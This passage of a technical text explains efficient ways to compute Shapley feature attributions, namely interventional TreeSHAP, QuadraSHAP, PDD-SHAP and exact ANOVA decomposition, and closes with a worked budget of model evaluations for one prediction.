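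For higher K, Hu and Wang combine the average changes when a feature joins very small subsets and very large ones. For K = 3 or 4, they count 2d evaluations per feature, but each of these is a difference between two model outputs. The features share many of these outputs, so all d features together need at most d² + d + 2 outputs per baseline. With 30 features, that is at most 932, whereas evaluating every subset would take more than a billion.

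A boosted-tree model whose trees have a depth of at most 4 has K ≤ 4, because each path through a tree can combine at most four features. For other models K is often unknown, and guessing too low can give badly wrong attributions. For example, if the model is the product of ten features, and every feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, each attribution should be 0.1, but the formula for K = 4 gives −0.25. The mistake is detectable in this case because the attributions sum to −2.5 instead of 1. Hu and Wang suggest raising K in steps of two until the attributions stop changing.

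### Decision trees

Interventional TreeSHAP computes the exact Shapley attributions of a tree model for each baseline. As *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains, we can treat each tree separately, because the attributions for an average of trees are the averages of the trees' attributions.

For a given input x and baseline z, each leaf of a tree places simple conditions on the mixed inputs that reach it. Wherever x and z would take different branches on the way to the leaf, the feature tested there has to come from x or from z. Suppose a leaf with value v needs a features from x and b features from z. When we restore features in random order, a feature it needs from x brings the input to this leaf only if it is the last of the a features to arrive and all b others are still missing. The probability of this is

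(a − 1)!·b!/(a + b)!

so the feature receives v times that amount. By the same argument, a feature needed from z takes the input away from the leaf with probability a!·(b − 1)!/(a + b)!, and receives minus v times that amount.

We can write the running example as a tree that first tests x2 and returns 0 if x2 = 0. If x2 = 2, it tests x1 and returns 4 or 8. For the baseline z = (0, 0), the leaf with value 8 is reached only when both features come from x, so each receives 8/2 = 4. The leaf with value 4 is reached only when feature 2 comes from x and feature 1 comes from z, so feature 2 receives 2 and feature 1 receives −2. The totals are 2 for feature 1 and 6 for feature 2, as before.

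One pass through the tree collects these amounts for all the leaves, so the work per baseline is at most proportional to the number of nodes, and features the tree never tests don't add to it. This removes the error from sampling orders but not from sampling baselines.

Using more background rows reduces the error but increases the computation, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes. For oblivious trees, which use the same test at every node of a given depth, the paper gives an algorithm that computes the exact attributions with the whole training set as baselines. The only remaining error comes from using the training set in place of the population.

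The original TreeSHAP, from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), needs no baselines. When a tree splits on a removed feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. Its worst-case running time is proportional to T·L·D², for T trees with L leaves each and a maximum depth of D. But in general its results do not converge to the marginal attributions as the training set grows, so it can't replace the interventional version.

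### Models built from products

Some models multiply one factor for each feature. The Cox model, which medical researchers use to study survival, calculates a patient's relative risk this way. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley attributions for such products and for sums of them.

Let u_j be the factor for feature j at the input x, and v_j the factor at the baseline. Instead of drawing a random order, we can let every feature arrive at a random time between 0 and 1. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t, so its factor averages (1 − t)·v_j + t·u_j. The arrivals are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the attribution is

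φ_i = (u_i − v_i) · ∫ [product of ((1 − t)·v_j + t·u_j) over all j ≠ i] dt, for t from 0 to 1

In the running example with the baseline (0, 0), the term x1·x2 gives feature 1 an attribution of 2 times the integral of 2t from 0 to 1, which is 2. The term x2² adds nothing to feature 1, so feature 1's total attribution is 2, as expected.

The integrand is a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, integrates it exactly from its values at d/2 points, rounded up. Using fewer points introduces an error, but Mohammadi and colleagues derive an upper bound on it from the factors, so one can choose enough points for a given accuracy before starting the computation. The work is proportional to the number of products, baselines, features and points multiplied together.

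For a Cox model with 396,065 features and 30 patients as baselines, exact integration required 198,033 points and took about 311 seconds per explanation. With a permitted error of one millionth, the program selected 41 to 53 points and took 0.36 seconds. The largest actual error was less than a fifth of that limit.

Another experiment compared QuadraSHAP with KernelSHAP on text classifiers with 5,000 features and 30 background texts. KernelSHAP's largest error in a text was typically 10% to 43% of the largest attribution, while QuadraSHAP's errors were negligible. The comparison was a little unfair to KernelSHAP, because it had only 1,000 samples for 5,000 features and ran on a CPU while QuadraSHAP used a GPU.

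The guarantee covers only the numerical integration for the chosen baselines. Mohammadi and colleagues used eight training samples as the background in one experiment, and they say explicitly that the guarantee does not cover the error of representing the population by those eight. In the running example, eight random baselines give feature 2's attribution a standard error of 1.26, so integrating to within one millionth would hardly improve the estimate.

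The product structure also restricts which output we can explain. For logistic regression, the method explains the odds rather than the probability, because only the odds are a product. Odds and relative risks can be very large for a few baselines, so averaging them may require more baselines than averaging a probability.

### Learning the components once

All these methods repeat some of the work for each new prediction. Explaining thousands of predictions can take fewer model evaluations if we estimate the component functions themselves. PDD-SHAP, by Gevaert and Saeys, does this for components up to a chosen order k. It estimates F_S at each of N background rows, using the same N rows as baselines. It then subtracts the components it has already fitted for smaller subsets and trains a small regression tree to predict what is left. To explain a new prediction, it evaluates the fitted components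 and divides each one equally among its features, without running the original model.

This takes about N² evaluations per subset. With 20 features, k = 2 and 100 rows, there are 210 main effects and pairs, so training takes about 2.1 million evaluations. Computing the same components directly for 100 predictions, with the same 100 baselines, would take about as many. After training, each further prediction takes almost no computation.

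On a dataset of Californian house prices with ten features, training with k = 2 and explaining 1,000 predictions took 1.65 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for the fastest alternative. This speed advantage disappears when there are many components. On a dataset with 82 features, k = 2 took 120 seconds, slower than one of the sampling methods.

For most of Gevaert and Saeys's datasets, the attributions with k = 2 had an R² of about 0.9 or higher against those from subset sampling, where 1 would mean a perfect match. They expect high-order components to matter less because the Shapley attribution divides each component by its order. But dividing a component among more features doesn't reduce its total, and there are far more subsets of high order than of low order.

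PDD-SHAP therefore avoids sampling orders, but it adds two errors, one from the components it leaves out and one from imperfect fitting. We can estimate their combined size for a prediction by comparing the sum of the fitted components with f(x), which takes one model evaluation. The comparison doesn't reveal the sampling error from the background rows, because that error becomes part of the fitted components. It affects every later explanation in a similar way, so it does not average out across predictions.

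If every feature has finitely many values, we can compute the components without fitting or sampling. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* does this for the generalized ANOVA decomposition by solving a linear system, which gives every component of every prediction. The system has one unknown and needs one model evaluation for each combination of feature values. With 13 yes-or-no features, which is close to the practical limit, its matrix has 67 million entries.

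When only r different combinations occur in the data, a smaller system with r unknowns is enough, and it uses the model's output only at those combinations. But the components can then depend on which unknowns we choose. The method also assumes the probabilities of the combinations are known, so if we estimate them from data, the sampling error remains. If the features are dependent, we should use the stored table of outputs instead to compute the average over baselines.

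### A worked budget

Suppose a model with 20 features returns a probability, and we want the Shapley attributions for one prediction with standard errors of at most 0.01. We start with a pilot run of 100 random baselines, with one random order for each, which takes 2,001 evaluations. For each feature we compute the standard deviation s of the 100 recorded changes. Say the largest is 0.3. The number of baselines we need is

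n = (0.3/0.01)² = 900

and the number of evaluations is 900 × 20 + 1 = 18,001, including the pilot. At a millisecond each, this takes 18 seconds.

The pilot gives only a rough estimate of s. If the changes are approximately normally distributed, we could plausibly need between 700 and 1,200 baselines. It is therefore worth recomputing the standard errors after 900 baselines and adding more baselines if the errors are still too large.

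To compare this with other methods, we need A and B separately. We can estimate B by drawing two independent orders for each pilot baseline and taking half the average squared difference between the two results. This increases the number of evaluations in the pilot to 3,901. Suppose we find A = 0.06 and B = 0.03, which add up to 0.3².

| Method | Baselines | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| One random order per baseline | 900 | 18,001 |
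| An order and its reverse, if K ≤ 2 | 600 | 23,401 |
| KernelSHAP with 1,000 subsets | more than 600 | more than 600,000 |
| Every subset of features | 600 | 629,145,001 |

For a tree model, interventional TreeSHAP would need 600 baselines and one pass through each tree per baseline. Thinning could reduce the number of baselines further. With one random order per baseline, thinning would reduce that number by less than its usual factor of two to three, because it lowers only the part of the variance that comes from A.

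Estimating a single component takes fewer evaluations. If the anchored interaction of two features also had a standard deviation of 0.3, we would again need 900 baselines, but only four evaluations for each, or 3,600 in total.

For a target standard error of 0.005, the Shapley attributions require 3,600 baselines and 72,001 evaluations. With only 1,000 rows of data, we can still run 3,600 orders by reusing rows. But the standard error relative to the population cannot fall below √(0.06/1,000) ≈ 0.0077, so reaching 0.005 would take at least 2,400 rows.
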